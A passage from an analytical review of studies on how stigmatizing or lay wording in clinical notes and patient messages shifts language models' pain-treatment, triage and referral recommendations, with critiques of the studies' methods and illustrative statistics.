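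The sickle cell note, for example, may be familiar to the models because it borrows from the 2018 chart, which teachers now use as an example of stigmatizing language. *Beyond Words*, a paper on medical education, recommends that students compare the two versions of that chart, noting small contrasts such as "with 10/10 pain" and "stating he has 10/10 pain". Huang and colleagues' pair contains nearly the same contrast. If the chart was in the models' training data, along with the finding that it biases readers, the models may have been more careful with this patient than with a new one. This is speculation, but researchers can avoid the problem by writing new cases. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, did so for six patients, including one in a sickle cell crisis, and kept the cases unpublished until the models had answered.

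The ranking of models is not a reliable guide for a hospital choosing one. Qwen and DeepSeek had the largest falls overall, but the most affected model differed by condition: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia. Huang and colleagues suggest that training data and safety training explain the differences between models. But they compared finished products from different companies, which also differ in many other ways.

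A model that rarely chooses the most intensive option for any patient will look resistant to stigmatizing language because it has little room to recommend less. Young and Matthews found that this baseline varies widely, with the same reference patient receiving the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

In a test of opioid prescribing, Roy, Yu and Hernandez-Boussard's *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) addresses the same problem by also reporting the share of its original score that a model keeps. A fall from 75 to 50 and a fall from 30 to 20 are equally bad by this measure because the model keeps two-thirds of its score in both cases, even though the first is a fall of 25 points and the second only 10.

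### Why attitudes fell everywhere

The attitude questionnaire was the ten-item Positive Attitudes toward Sickle Cell Patients Scale (PASS). Ratanawongsa et al. (2009) developed it in *Health care provider attitudes toward patients with acute vaso-occlusive crisis* to measure how clinicians regard patients in a sickle cell pain crisis. They thought it might help researchers study how those attitudes affect communication and care, but only "with further evidence". The trainees in the 2018 experiment answered a seven-item version. Huang and colleagues had the models, acting as simulated clinicians, complete the scale for all four patients, three of whom don't have sickle cell disease.

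Attitude scores dropped sharply for every model in every condition. Treatment scores were less consistent, and some models' choices stayed fairly stable for some patients. Huang and colleagues conclude that stigmatizing language degrades a model's underlying representation of the patient even when the model recommends fair treatment.

One simpler explanation is that the attitude scale is more sensitive than the treatment score. A model might favor the 100-point option by a wide margin after the neutral note and by a narrow margin after the stigmatizing one, but still pick it both times, so its treatment score wouldn't change. The attitude scale has ten separate ratings, which give the same shift many more chances to affect the result.

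Roy and colleagues show that a coarse question can hide differences in what models recommend. They gave four models post-operative cases from Q-PAIN, a set of written pain cases, and asked whether to prescribe an opioid. All four recommended one almost every time, so the yes-or-no answers could not reveal differences between patients. The models differed only when asked how much to prescribe. Huang and colleagues' four options are better than two, but still coarser than a ten-item scale.

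The two questions also depend on different information. When a model chooses a treatment, it can use the diagnosis, vital signs, lab results and what it has learned about medical guidelines, all of which are the same for both versions of the note. When it rates a clinician's attitude, the tone of the note is one of the few things it can use.

Finally, the model may be accurately predicting how a clinician would respond. Research on trainees shows that clinicians think less of a patient after reading a stigmatizing chart. A model that has learned this should give lower ratings after the stigmatizing note when the prompt tells it to answer as a clinician. Those ratings would show that the model can predict clinicians' judgments, but they would reveal little about any bias of its own. Huang and colleagues measured only the model's answers. To support a claim about its internal representation,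 researchers would have to examine its internal activity.

A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) scores the reasoning separately from the final answer, which can reveal stigma that a multiple-choice answer hides. Its main measure counts reasoning as stigmatizing if at least one passage is rated 2 or higher on a five-point severity scale. A stricter version requires a 3, so the reported amount of stigma depends partly on the threshold. The written reasoning also may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

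The attitude results could matter for tasks where tone is part of the output. Huang and colleagues worry that models could damage patients' trust if hospitals use them to draft messages. The concern is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test drafting, so it can't show whether a lower attitude score leads to a colder message.

### How much of the effect is wording?

Huang and colleagues describe linguistic framing as the only thing that varied. The outburst at the nurse is not the only exception. Some pairs change nothing but the tone, while others also change the patient's history, behavior or examination findings:

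| Condition | Stigmatizing | Neutral | What changes besides tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | "claims that his symptoms have not improved" | "His symptoms have not improved" | Nothing |
| Cirrhosis | "refuses to take a beta blocker" | "prefers not to take a beta blocker" | Perhaps how firmly he objects |
| Obesity | "no-showed to the low-impact exercise class" | "did not have time to attend" | The reason for his absence is missing |
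| Sickle cell disease | "poorly compliant with hydroxyurea" | "unable to get his last hydroxyurea refill" | Whether he had the drug to take |
| Fibromyalgia | "refuses to try an exercise program" without medication | "eager to try" medication so that he can exercise | His willingness to exercise |
| Cirrhosis | "Uncooperative with neuro exam" | "Defers neuro exam" | Possibly his mental state |

The wording of the first pair shouldn't change a model's answer, because the patient reports the same thing in both versions and the writer of the stigmatizing note gives no evidence that the patient is wrong. The two fibromyalgia notes, however, give different impressions of whether the patient is willing to exercise, which a physician would want to know when deciding between an exercise program and medication. Some of the large effect in fibromyalgia may come from such changes.

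Some of the changed facts could justify more care. In the stigmatizing version, the man with cirrhosis is also "irritable". Irritability and poor cooperation can be early signs of hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, so a careful clinician might examine him more thoroughly or admit him. If a model did the same, its treatment score could rise, which would make the harm from stigmatizing wording look smaller than it is.

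Doubt phrases reduced treatment more than blame or maligning phrases did, which is the best evidence that wording matters by itself. Most doubt phrases replace a plain statement with "claims", "insists" or "supposedly" and leave the facts alone, whereas blame and maligning phrases more often remove a reason or add an incident. If changed facts caused the whole effect, blame and maligning phrases should have reduced treatment more. The evidence is not conclusive because a few doubt phrases do alter examination findings. For example, "dramatic wincing" replaces "apparent pain" when the man with the bad knee puts weight on his leg.

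Other researchers could investigate this without a new experiment, because Huang and colleagues have published their notes, code and raw model outputs. They could separate insertions such as "claims" from those that change a fact, and check whether notes containing only the first kind get lower treatment scores.

### Thousands of answers about four patients

The number of queries makes the results look more certain than they are. In the invented example, if model A's 128 answers to each note were independent, the standard error of its −25-point effect would be about 3.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −32 to −18. That estimate is precise only for this model and this pair of notes, because the 128 patients share one medical history and one set of phrases and differ mainly in name.

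To estimate the effect on patients in general, researchers need many different cases. If the average effects in the four conditions were −40, −25, −15 and −4 points (again, invented numbers), the mean would be −21. But with only four cases that vary this much, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would run from about −45 to +3, which includes zero. Asking about the same four patients a million more times would hardly narrow the interval. Adding ten more conditions, or several patients per condition, would narrow it far more.

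Nine models from different developers shifted in the same direction, as did human trainees in separate experiments, so the finding is probably not a fluke. The small number of cases mainly makes it hard to tell how large the effect is and which conditions are most vulnerable. The ranking of the four conditions could change if the same experts wrote a second note for each.

Young and Matthews argue that researchers should measure how often a model changes its answer to an identical prompt before treating any difference as bias. They cite an earlier study in which a clinical AI agent changed its action in 8.7% of repeated pairs. The rate was 17.9% for decisions about caution with controlled substances, which include opioids.

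Averaging over many queries removes most of this noise, so it is unlikely to explain the consistent fall that Huang and colleagues found. The noise matters much more for individual patients. If a model recommends weaker treatment for one man after the stigmatizing note than after the neutral one, the difference could be chance. A hospital that tested only a few pairs of notes by hand could easily miss a real wording effect or see one where none exists.

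### Is less care worse care?

The scoring assumes that more comprehensive care is better. This is reasonable for a man whose severe sickle cell pain has not responded to opioids at home, but more debatable for the other patients. A physician might sensibly delay an MRI for knee pain, and pregabalin helps only some people with fibromyalgia and can cause dizziness and weight gain. A model that recommends less care in such cases isn't necessarily making a mistake.

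Roy and colleagues' test shows how a score like this could rank a wrong answer higher than the correct one. For each post-operative case they used, a clinical expert had marked the lower dose, one week's supply of an opioid, as correct. A scale that gave more points for more treatment would give the wrong answer, four weeks' supply, the higher score.

The inconsistency is a problem even if the lower-scoring treatment is acceptable. If two notes differ only in tone and a model recommends different care for each, something irrelevant has affected its recommendation. If the model recommended too much care after the neutral note, the stigmatizing language happened to correct the mistake, but that can't be relied on. The score doesn't measure how often the change would leave a patient worse off. To measure that, clinicians would have to judge which of the four options was right for each patient,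 preferably without knowing which version of the note the model had read.

The size of the effect probably also depends on the answer options. Roy and colleagues gave four models the same 80 case descriptions twice, first with dose options of one week or four weeks, then with two weeks and "none of the above" added. GPT-5.4, which Huang and colleagues also tested, agreed with the expert's dose 86% of the time with two options and 59% with four. Agreement fell by an average of 21 percentage points across the four models.

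Huang and colleagues gave their models the same options after both versions of the note, so the options alone don't explain the result. But the −25-point effect on their scale might have been smaller or larger with a different set of options. With two options worth 50 points, for instance, a model slightly less confident about the best treatment has two intermediate answers to choose from. Clinicians also rarely choose from four options. They order several tests and drugs at once, and can change the plan an hour later.

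### What the experiment leaves open

No clinicians answered the same questions about the same patients, so the experiment can't show whether models exacerbate human bias, reproduce it or respond to stigmatizing language less than a physician would. The residents in 2018 read a similar sickle cell chart, but they chose from different treatment options and the researchers scored their answers on a different scale. A direct comparison would need clinicians and models to answer identical questions, as in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares models' triage recommendations with those of physicians.

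Huang and colleagues also ran the models with reasoning off or at a minimal setting, so the models wrote little or nothing before answering. The main results therefore apply best to quick answers. In a follow-up test, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Hospitals may use the same models with more reasoning, which could make the effect smaller, depending on the model and how the hospital sets it up.

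No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models. Two related audits from November 2026 used models from the same period or earlier, and neither varied stigmatizing language. The newest model Roy and colleagues tested was GPT-5.4, from March 2026. Young and Matthews tested models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These results can go out of date quickly. When researchers first ran the Q-PAIN cases on GPT-3, its probability of denying treatment was about 25%. Roy and colleagues found a probability of about three in a million for GPT-4o-mini on the post-operative cases. Stigmatizing language might likewise have less influence on newer models, but the Q-PAIN result is also a reason for caution, because the models' choice of dose still changed with the answer options even after the refusals disappeared.

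## Does wording change whom AI triage puts first?

Triage ranks patients against each other, so a model can recommend sensible care for everyone and still get the order wrong. The best evidence on order comes from an experiment that Philip Jarrett, Andrew Jamieson and colleagues ran on real emergency records. *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), a news release from their university, UT Southwestern, describes how adding a single detail could make a model pass over the patient who later got worse. Some of those details were facts about the patient rather than just changes in wording, so the experiment only partly tests the effect of wording.

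### Two patients who looked equally ill

Jarrett's team used emergency records from two academic hospitals, Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess in Massachusetts. They paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival but of whom only one later deteriorated. Three open-source models read neutral summaries of both patients and judged which was more likely to deteriorate and which should have priority. The team then added one detail, such as a history of frequent emergency visits, to the summary of the patient who later deteriorated, and asked the models again.

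With the neutral summaries, all three models picked the right patient at rates well above chance. The experiment is an outcome-grounded test, meaning it scores a model against what later happened to real patients. This is a firmer standard than the expert opinion or earlier model answers used in most studies of this kind.

Outcomes are still an imperfect way to judge which patient should come first. A patient may have stayed stable because staff treated him at once, so a model that puts him first gets no credit for a sensible choice. Some of the switches counted as harmful were therefore probably harmless. But this can't explain why adding one phrase changes which patient a model puts first, since the two patients and their outcomes are the same both times.

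### Counting harmful switches

A harmful switch occurs when the model picks the patient who later deteriorated on the neutral summaries, then picks the other patient once the detail is there. Suppose that a model judges 1,000 pairs twice. All the counts in this table are invented:

| | Right after the detail | Wrong after the detail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 610 | 90 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 270 | 300 |
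| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

The model makes 90 harmful switches, which is 9% of all pairs and 12.9% of the 700 pairs it originally got right. Its accuracy falls by only 6 percentage points, from 70% to 64%, because the detail also moves 30 pairs from wrong to right. All three figures describe the same result, so a reader comparing two studies has to check which one each study reports.

The 30 helpful switches matter because a model that sometimes changes its answer at random will switch in both directions, even when the added detail has no effect. A large excess of harmful switches over helpful ones is therefore better evidence that the detail is responsible than the number of harmful switches alone.

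The usual way to evaluate AI triage can miss this kind of error. For example, Ashour and El-Banna's pooled result, about 87 correctly ordered pairs in 100, includes many easy pairs, such as a patient in shock and one with a sprained ankle, and averages over all patients. If only 5% of the patients who deteriorate have a stigmatizing detail in their record, and the model's accuracy for those patients falls by 6 points, its overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points (0.05 × 6).

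For the affected patients, however, a 6-point loss could cancel much of the benefit of using AI. In the four studies where Ashour and El-Banna could directly compare AI-assisted triage with an alternative, the AI ordered between 6.5 and 12 more pairs correctly out of every 100. Comparing the loss with these gains is rough because the patients and models differ. The reviewers also caution that ordering pairs well doesn't show that a system makes better decisions at the cutoffs that matter in practice, or that patients do better.

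### Frequent visitors and psychiatric histories

Frequent use of the emergency department was the label with the most consistent effect. According to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026), this label caused harmful switches in every model and in both hospitals' records, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%.

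These figures are unlikely to be flukes, because the team ran 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of added detail. If those were spread evenly across the kinds of detail, three models and two hospitals, each combination would have about 2,050 comparisons, and a rate of 9.4% would have a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. But the "up to" figures are for the most affected combination of model and hospital. Alexander notes that the results varied a lot by model, so a typical rate could be much lower. Neither she nor the university reports how many pairs switched in the helpful direction.

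Some additions, such as race, language and insurance status, caused no consistent harmful shifts. This suggests that the other labels' effects weren't simply the result of adding an extra line to the note.

The rates also don't measure what share of patients in a real department would lose their place. Jarrett's team added the detail to the patient who later deteriorated, so any model that gives less priority to frequent visitors will look bad. In a real waiting room, some frequent visitors are in no danger, and moving them down can be correct. The experiment does show that a model can give such a label more weight than signs of danger it had identified in the same patient's record a moment earlier, whether or not frequent visits carry real information about risk.

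### Stigmatizing phrases that change the facts

Jarrett's team also compared neutral and stigmatizing ways of describing a patient's history. The stigmatizing phrase caused more harmful switches in every case, with 14 to 71 more per 1,000 pairs. This comparison is better evidence about wording than the effect of adding a label, because both summaries contain an extra phrase.

However, the two examples that UT Southwestern gives differ in more than tone. The last column below gives invented pairs that would keep the facts the same:

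| Neutral phrase | Stigmatizing phrase | What else changes | A pair that changes only wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" | "17 visits in the past 12 months" | The chronic conditions disappear and a visit count appears | "17 visits this year" / "frequent flyer, 17 visits this year" |
| "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" | "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" | Whether he is in treatment, whether he injects and when he last used | "injects heroin, last use today" / "IV heroin abuser, last use today" |

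"17 visits in the past 12 months" contains no judgmental word. It may make a reader think less of the patient, but any clinician could write this count without meaning to criticize. The title of the team's journal article refers to "clinically stigmatizing information", which describes the experiment better than "stigmatizing language" would.

The changed facts don't all affect priority in the same direction. The neutral phrase in the first pair mentions chronic conditions, which are a reason to worry about a patient, so it may keep him from being passed over and could explain part of the gap. In the heroin pair, the neutral note describes the patient who is usually safer, the one on maintenance therapy. Using heroin that day raises the risk of an overdose, and injecting it raises the risk of a bloodstream infection. If a model gives the man who used heroin today less priority than the man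 in treatment, the difference in facts makes that choice harder to defend.

So the 1.4 to 7.1 points reflect both wording and information. The effect of wording alone could be smaller, or larger if some of the added facts raised the patient's priority. To separate the two effects, researchers could rerun the experiment on the same records with pairs like those in the last column.

### When the referring doctor is dismissive

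Emergency departments triage patients over minutes or hours, while specialist clinics do it over weeks or months, usually from another doctor's letter. In *AI-Assisted Rheumatology Triage Changes With Referral Framing*, Omar, Naffaa and colleagues (2026) tested how the framing of such letters affects models when the clinical findings stay the same.

Rheumatologists treat inflammatory diseases of the joints, muscles and blood vessels. Delay can be serious because some of these diseases destroy joints and one, giant cell arteritis, can cause sudden blindness. Triaging their referrals is a plausible target for automation. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, describes it as a high-volume administrative task that takes up senior specialists' time, and as only moderately accurate and reproducible when humans do it.

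Omar and colleagues had physicians write 30 vignettes and used three rephrasings of each so that the results wouldn't depend on one version of the text. They then added cues from a list of 57, covering the patient's demographics, the clinical context and the way the writer or patient communicated. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered more than 200,000 queries. The team graded 16 parts of each answer, including the urgency assigned to the case, against answers that physicians had validated.

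Without any cues, the models did well, with an overall agreement of 0.869 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The largest shifts came from how the letter framed the case and described the patient, although the researchers had expected demographic cues to have the most effect.

When the description presented the patient as anxious, the models attributed the same symptoms to psychological causes in 13.1% of answers, compared with 4.5% at baseline. The odds of a psychological explanation were 3.2 times as high for patients described as anxious as for those described as stoic. Omar and colleagues worry that this could lead clinics to relabel physical disease as functional, meaning that the symptoms are real but no physical damage explains them. A clinic that accepts this label may delay the patient's appointment or not offer one.

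Anxiety is a more ambiguous cue than "claims" or "supposedly". A doctor may reasonably mention it as a fact about the patient's state of mind. But people in severe pain or afraid of losing the use of their hands are often anxious, so it is weak evidence against a joint disease. Human listeners may also react less to this word than to others. In the handoff experiment by Wesevich and colleagues, biased language changed attitudes in every case except that of the boy whom the speaker called anxious. But the experiment measured only attitudes, and a listener can like a patient just as much while believing that his chest tightness is psychological.

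A dismissive remark from the referring doctor lowered the models' agreement with the validated answers, mainly because the models rated cases as less urgent. Omar and colleagues call this anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first opinion one hears. The effect on urgency was statistically significant (p = 0.01) in an analysis that counted vignettes instead of queries, so the number of queries did not inflate its significance.

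A family doctor's remark that a case is probably minor may also contain information, because the doctor has examined the patient and the model has not. A specialist might give the remark some weight, especially if the letter contains few test results. But the vignettes gave the clinical findings, and family doctors refer patients partly so that someone with more expertise can judge those findings. If the model adopts the family doctor's impression, it provides less of an independent check.

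This makes the result relevant to records that contain copied text. A dismissive sentence in an emergency note might have been copied from the note of a colleague who saw the patient for five minutes last year. Omar and colleagues tested short referral cases, so we can't tell from their experiment whether a model would give an old, copied opinion as much weight as a fresh one.

### When any added sentence changes the answer

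Some shifts depend more on whether a description is present than on whether it is favorable. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested favorable and unfavorable descriptors for 32 characteristics that shouldn't by themselves determine a triage level. For example, a patient might be described as having had no emergency visits in the past year or several in six months. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, assigned an ESI level to 220 emergency records with the favorable descriptor, the unfavorable one, or neither.

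For about three-quarters of the characteristics, the average level differed significantly between the two versions. With 32 tests at the 5% threshold, chance would produce only one or two of these results, so most of the differences are probably real. But for some characteristics, both versions moved the level in the same direction. Zhang concludes that the model was reacting to particular words without understanding them.

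A more charitable explanation is that clinicians usually mention something for a reason, so a sentence saying that a patient has no history of violence at home may suggest that somebody had grounds to ask. A model that has learned this pattern from real notes could treat the topic itself as a clue, whether the sentence affirms or denies it. Zhang's experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

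The study has other limits. It used one model that is now old, and its records contained little more than a chief complaint, vital signs and a pain score, so a single added sentence made up a large part of what the model read. Its main comparison didn't include patient outcomes. ChatGPT drafted the descriptors, and although Zhang removed some that gave away clinical information, others remain. A triage nurse would want to know, for example, that one patient "expresses fear of a partner" and that another left the hospital within the past two weeks.

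A larger audit found the same pattern in children's records. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, added one phrase at a time to 352 pediatric emergency cases and recorded whether the ESI level changed. The prompt explicitly told the models to disregard details such as earlier visits, psychiatric history and substance use. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the level moved, for the model Qwen2.5-7B and for a version that the team had trained further on triage cases:

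| Added phrase | Original: less urgent | Original: more urgent | Retrained: less urgent | Retrained: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emergency visits in 6 months | 19.6 | 3.1 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
| Multiple visits for similar complaints | 19.3 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| No psychiatric history | 10.2 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Psychiatric diagnosis and hospitalization | 1.7 | 14.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| No substance use | 10.8 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 1.4 |
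| Active substance use disorder | 19.9 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 5.1 |

Both versions of Qwen gave identical answers when the team repeated the test five times, so these changes aren't random variation. The original model rated 19.3% of cases as less urgent when the "multiple visits" phrase was added, and 19.6% when the opposite phrase was added. In this model, the undertriage seems to come from mentioning visits at all, rather than from how frequent they were.

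This is a reason to be careful with any harmful-switch rate that compares a labeled summary with one without an added phrase. In Jarrett's experiment, the additions that had no consistent effect and the comparison of two phrasings both provide some protection against this problem. Comparing "17 visits in the past 12 months" with "no visits in the past 12 months" would provide more protection.

Psychiatric history made the original model rate children as more urgent, the opposite of what Jarrett's team found. Possible reasons include differences in the models, the patients' ages and the task, which was assigning a level in one study and choosing between two people in the other. Substance use disorder mostly lowered urgency in the original model but mostly raised it after retraining. A hospital therefore can't assume that a label lowers patients' priority just because it did so in another model.

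Averages can hide such changes. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model that Aljohani and colleagues tested, changed its answer in 41% of comparisons, yet its average shift was only −0.009 of an ESI level. The changes nearly canceled out because about half moved patients to a more urgent level and about half to a less urgent one.

### From pairs to a waiting room

Jarrett's models compared two patients at a time, but a triage nurse may have thirty waiting. A model could rank them all by comparing every pair and counting how many comparisons each patient wins. If a label turned 9% of a patient's 29 comparisons from wins into losses, that patient would have about 2.6 fewer wins and might drop two or three places. This is only an illustration, because Jarrett's pairs contained equally ill patients, and a label is less likely to reverse the order of a patient with a heart attack and one with a cut finger.

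Pairwise answers may also not add up to an order at all. A model can put Ana before Ben, Ben before Carl and Carl before Ana. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, measured how often this happens when small open models compare emergency patients. They used a score called the coefficient of consistency:

ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples) / (largest possible number of circular triples)

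Thirty patients form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, at most 1,120 of which can be circular. A hypothetical model that produced 112 circular triples would score 1 − 112/1,120 = 0.9. A score of 1 means the answers fit a single ranking.

Pokharel and colleagues also checked whether each model's ranking stayed similar when they drew a new sample of comparisons. On the emergency records, the Llama model had the fewest circular triples but the least stable rankings, while the Qwen model had the most circular triples and the most stable rankings. If a model's answers are circular, a patient's place depends partly on the method used to turn the comparisons into a ranking. If a patient drops two places after a researcher changes one phrase, the researcher would have to check that the ranking doesn't move that much without the change.

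A model can also be consistent and still be swayed by wording. Pokharel and colleagues note that their measures can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. A model that always put anyone labeled a "frequent flyer" last, and ordered everyone else sensibly, could score a perfect 1.

### What treatment questions miss

A ranking test can pick up changes too small to alter a treatment recommendation or a triage level. This is useful because models seem to favor the middle of the triage scale. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on conversations between nurses and patients and found that the models' predictions concentrated at the middle levels of urgency. If most patients get level 3, the level is little help in deciding which of them should go first.

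Suppose a model rates urgency on an invented scale from 0 to 100, where triage level 3 covers scores from 40 to 70. It gives the man with flank pain a 62 and a woman with abdominal pain a 58. If the stigmatizing version of his note lowers his score to 55, both patients are still at level 3, and the model may recommend the same blood tests, scan and pain relief for each as before. The woman would now go ahead of him, but a test that compared only triage levels or treatments would find no wording effect.

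The same sensitivity can make a small effect look large. A forced choice doesn't show how strongly a model prefers one patient over another, and swapping two patients whom a doctor will see within five minutes of each other does little harm. Researchers would need to measure the extra wait to know how much a switch matters.

Ranking tests also allow a clearer definition of a mistake. Huang and colleagues' treatment score assumes that more care is better, which is debatable. When only one of two patients later deteriorated, there is usually less doubt about who needed attention sooner.

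Finally, a treatment question covers one patient at a time and leaves out any effect on other patients' care. Stigmatizing language can change the order of patients because only some notes contain it, more often those of patients who are homeless or have a substance use disorder. When a model moves one of these patients down, someone whose note contains no such language moves up. If the language lowered every patient's urgency by the same amount, treatment scores would fall but the order would stay the same.

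## What happens when the case is told in the patient's own words?

Neutral and stigmatizing notes are both written by clinicians. When patients describe their own symptoms instead, in a portal message or to a chatbot, almost everything about the text changes at once.

Clinicians write down what a colleague needs to know, including which problems are absent. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) reprints a vignette, reused in many triage studies, in which a man with a swollen eye "denies any history of trauma, crusting, or change in vision" and his eyeball looks normal on examination. A patient may not think to mention that he can still see properly, and he can't examine his own eye.

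The lay version of the flank pain case kept every fact and came with a nurse's measurements. Left to himself, the man might type something more like this (also invented):

> hi, my side has been killing me since this morning and ive thrown up a couple times. took some ibuprofen but idk if its helping. its probably nothing but im kind of freaking out, should i get this checked??

The message has typos, strong emotion ("killing me") and a hedge ("probably nothing"). It leaves out which side hurts, the pain's spread to the groin, the pain score, the missed blood pressure drug and all vital signs.

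If a model rates this message as less urgent than the clinical note, the hedge may have lowered the rating, or the message may lack facts the model needs to rate it higher. The test's instructions for answering and its scoring method can also cause a difference. Most studies of lay text change more than one of these factors at a time.

### Changing the style of a message

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, came closest to changing style alone. They started with 61 cancer-patient questions written by GPT-4 and 147 real posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They rewrote each message in nine ways and gave all the versions to GPT-4, Palmyra-Med (a medical model) and two sizes of Llama 3. A small Llama model then labeled each reply yes or no on three points: whether it told the patient to manage at home, to visit a clinician, and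 to get a clinical resource such as a test.

To allow for random changes, the team put the original messages to the models again and subtracted that background rate. If a model changed 10% of its answers on a simple repeat and 15% after a rewrite, the table would show 5 points:

| Rewrite | Any change: self-manage | Any change: visit | Any change: resource | Less care: self-manage | Less care: visit | Less care: resource |
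|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | −0.6 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
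| All lowercase | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| All uppercase | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

Colorful language, meant to imitate a dramatic patient, had the largest effect on whether the models recommended self-management. But the 12.9 points include changes in both directions, and if both rates are shares of the same cases, about half of those changes led to less care and half to more. Typing everything in lowercase caused fewer changes, but nearly all of them led to less care.

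For the question about visits, the "less care" figure is higher than the "any change" figure in seven of the nine rows. Because both figures subtract the changes seen on a simple repeat, this would happen if the rewrites made changes toward more care rarer than they were on a repeat. So the rewrites seem to have pushed the models somewhat toward less care as well as making their answers less stable. Gourabathina and colleagues claim only that answers change, not that a given rewrite will reliably move them in one direction.

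Some of the reductions were mistakes when compared with clinicians' answers, which were available for 60% to 80% of the messages. Wrong advice to self-manage rose by 5.9 points after the colorful rewrite, compared with an average of 4.1 points across the nine rewrites. Overall accuracy barely changed, presumably because the models also made fewer errors in the other direction.

Women fared worse than men. After most rewrites, the models were more likely to drop a recommendation to see a clinician when the patient was a woman, including when she needed to see one. The models' self-management advice changed more often for men, but they more often wrongly advised women to stay at home. With extra spaces in the message, the error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for women. The men and women in the data wrote about different problems, which may explain part of this gap. However, the team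 found similar gaps when it removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender the model inferred.

The team also tested seven of the rewrites on 1,333 exam-style cases, some written as conversations, and measured whether the models found the diagnosis. Accuracy fell by about 7 points, and the drop was about the same whether the rewrite swapped the patient's gender or only added spaces. The models may have been sensitive to any change in the text, but such a uniform drop could also come from something in the procedure that all the rewritten runs shared.

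The experiment tested older models, GPT-4 from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024. The rewrites also have weaknesses, since a small Llama model wrote the colorful and uncertain versions. The colorful ones were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, so some of their effect may come from the added text, as in the triage experiments where any extra sentence changed the answer. The originals were already in lay language, so the experiment compares one patient's style with another's rather than a patient's message with a clinician's note. Doctors may also react to such changes, and *Sense and Sensitivity* tests this by giving physicians and models the same rewrites.

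### Real posts instead of textbook cases

Clinician-written vignettes might make models look better than they are, because the writer has already picked out the relevant facts. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies of self-triage, in which people decide for themselves whether and where to seek care. Only four tested language models. Three of those used invented vignettes, and none let patients enter their own symptoms.

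The fourth was the study by Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, who replaced invented cases with real ones. They drew 45 posts at random from a Reddit forum, with quotas so that the mix of symptoms matched what people enter into symptom-checking apps. Two physicians decided whether each post called for emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. The team then compared five models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on these posts and on the 45 older vignettes. The preprint, *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models* (2024), gives the models' average accuracy at each level:

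| Correct level | Clinician-written vignettes | Real posts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Non-emergency | 88.0% | 95.3% |
| Self-care | 18.7% | 6.2% |
| All cases | 57.8% | 67.6% |

The models were more accurate overall on the real posts than on the vignettes, the opposite of what one would expect if vignettes inflated their scores. But they were less accurate on the posts at two of the three levels of urgency. The published percentages are consistent with 2 emergencies, 30 non-emergencies and 13 self-care cases among the posts, compared with 15 of each among the vignettes. The models' advice was almost always to see a doctor in the next week or so, which was right for two-thirds of the posts but only one-third of the vignettes.

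If each level counted equally, accuracy on the real posts would be (50.0 + 95.3 + 6.2) / 3 = 50.5%, below the 57.8% for the vignettes. The emergency figure rests on only two posts, so even this adjusted comparison is shaky. Kopka and colleagues argue that researchers should sample cases from the situation they want to draw conclusions about. That is right for estimating how often a tool will be correct in use, but comparing the two sets can't show the effect of lay wording, because they describe different patients.

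The posts were also tidier than many real messages, because the team corrected typing errors and excluded posts that gave too little information. Models may have the most trouble with the excluded posts.

A newer and much larger benchmark also includes several types of text. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, combined 914 cases from five public sources and put them on one four-level scale:

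- A: stay at home and keep an eye on the symptoms
- B: make a doctor's appointment for the coming weeks
- C: get to a doctor in the next day or two
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

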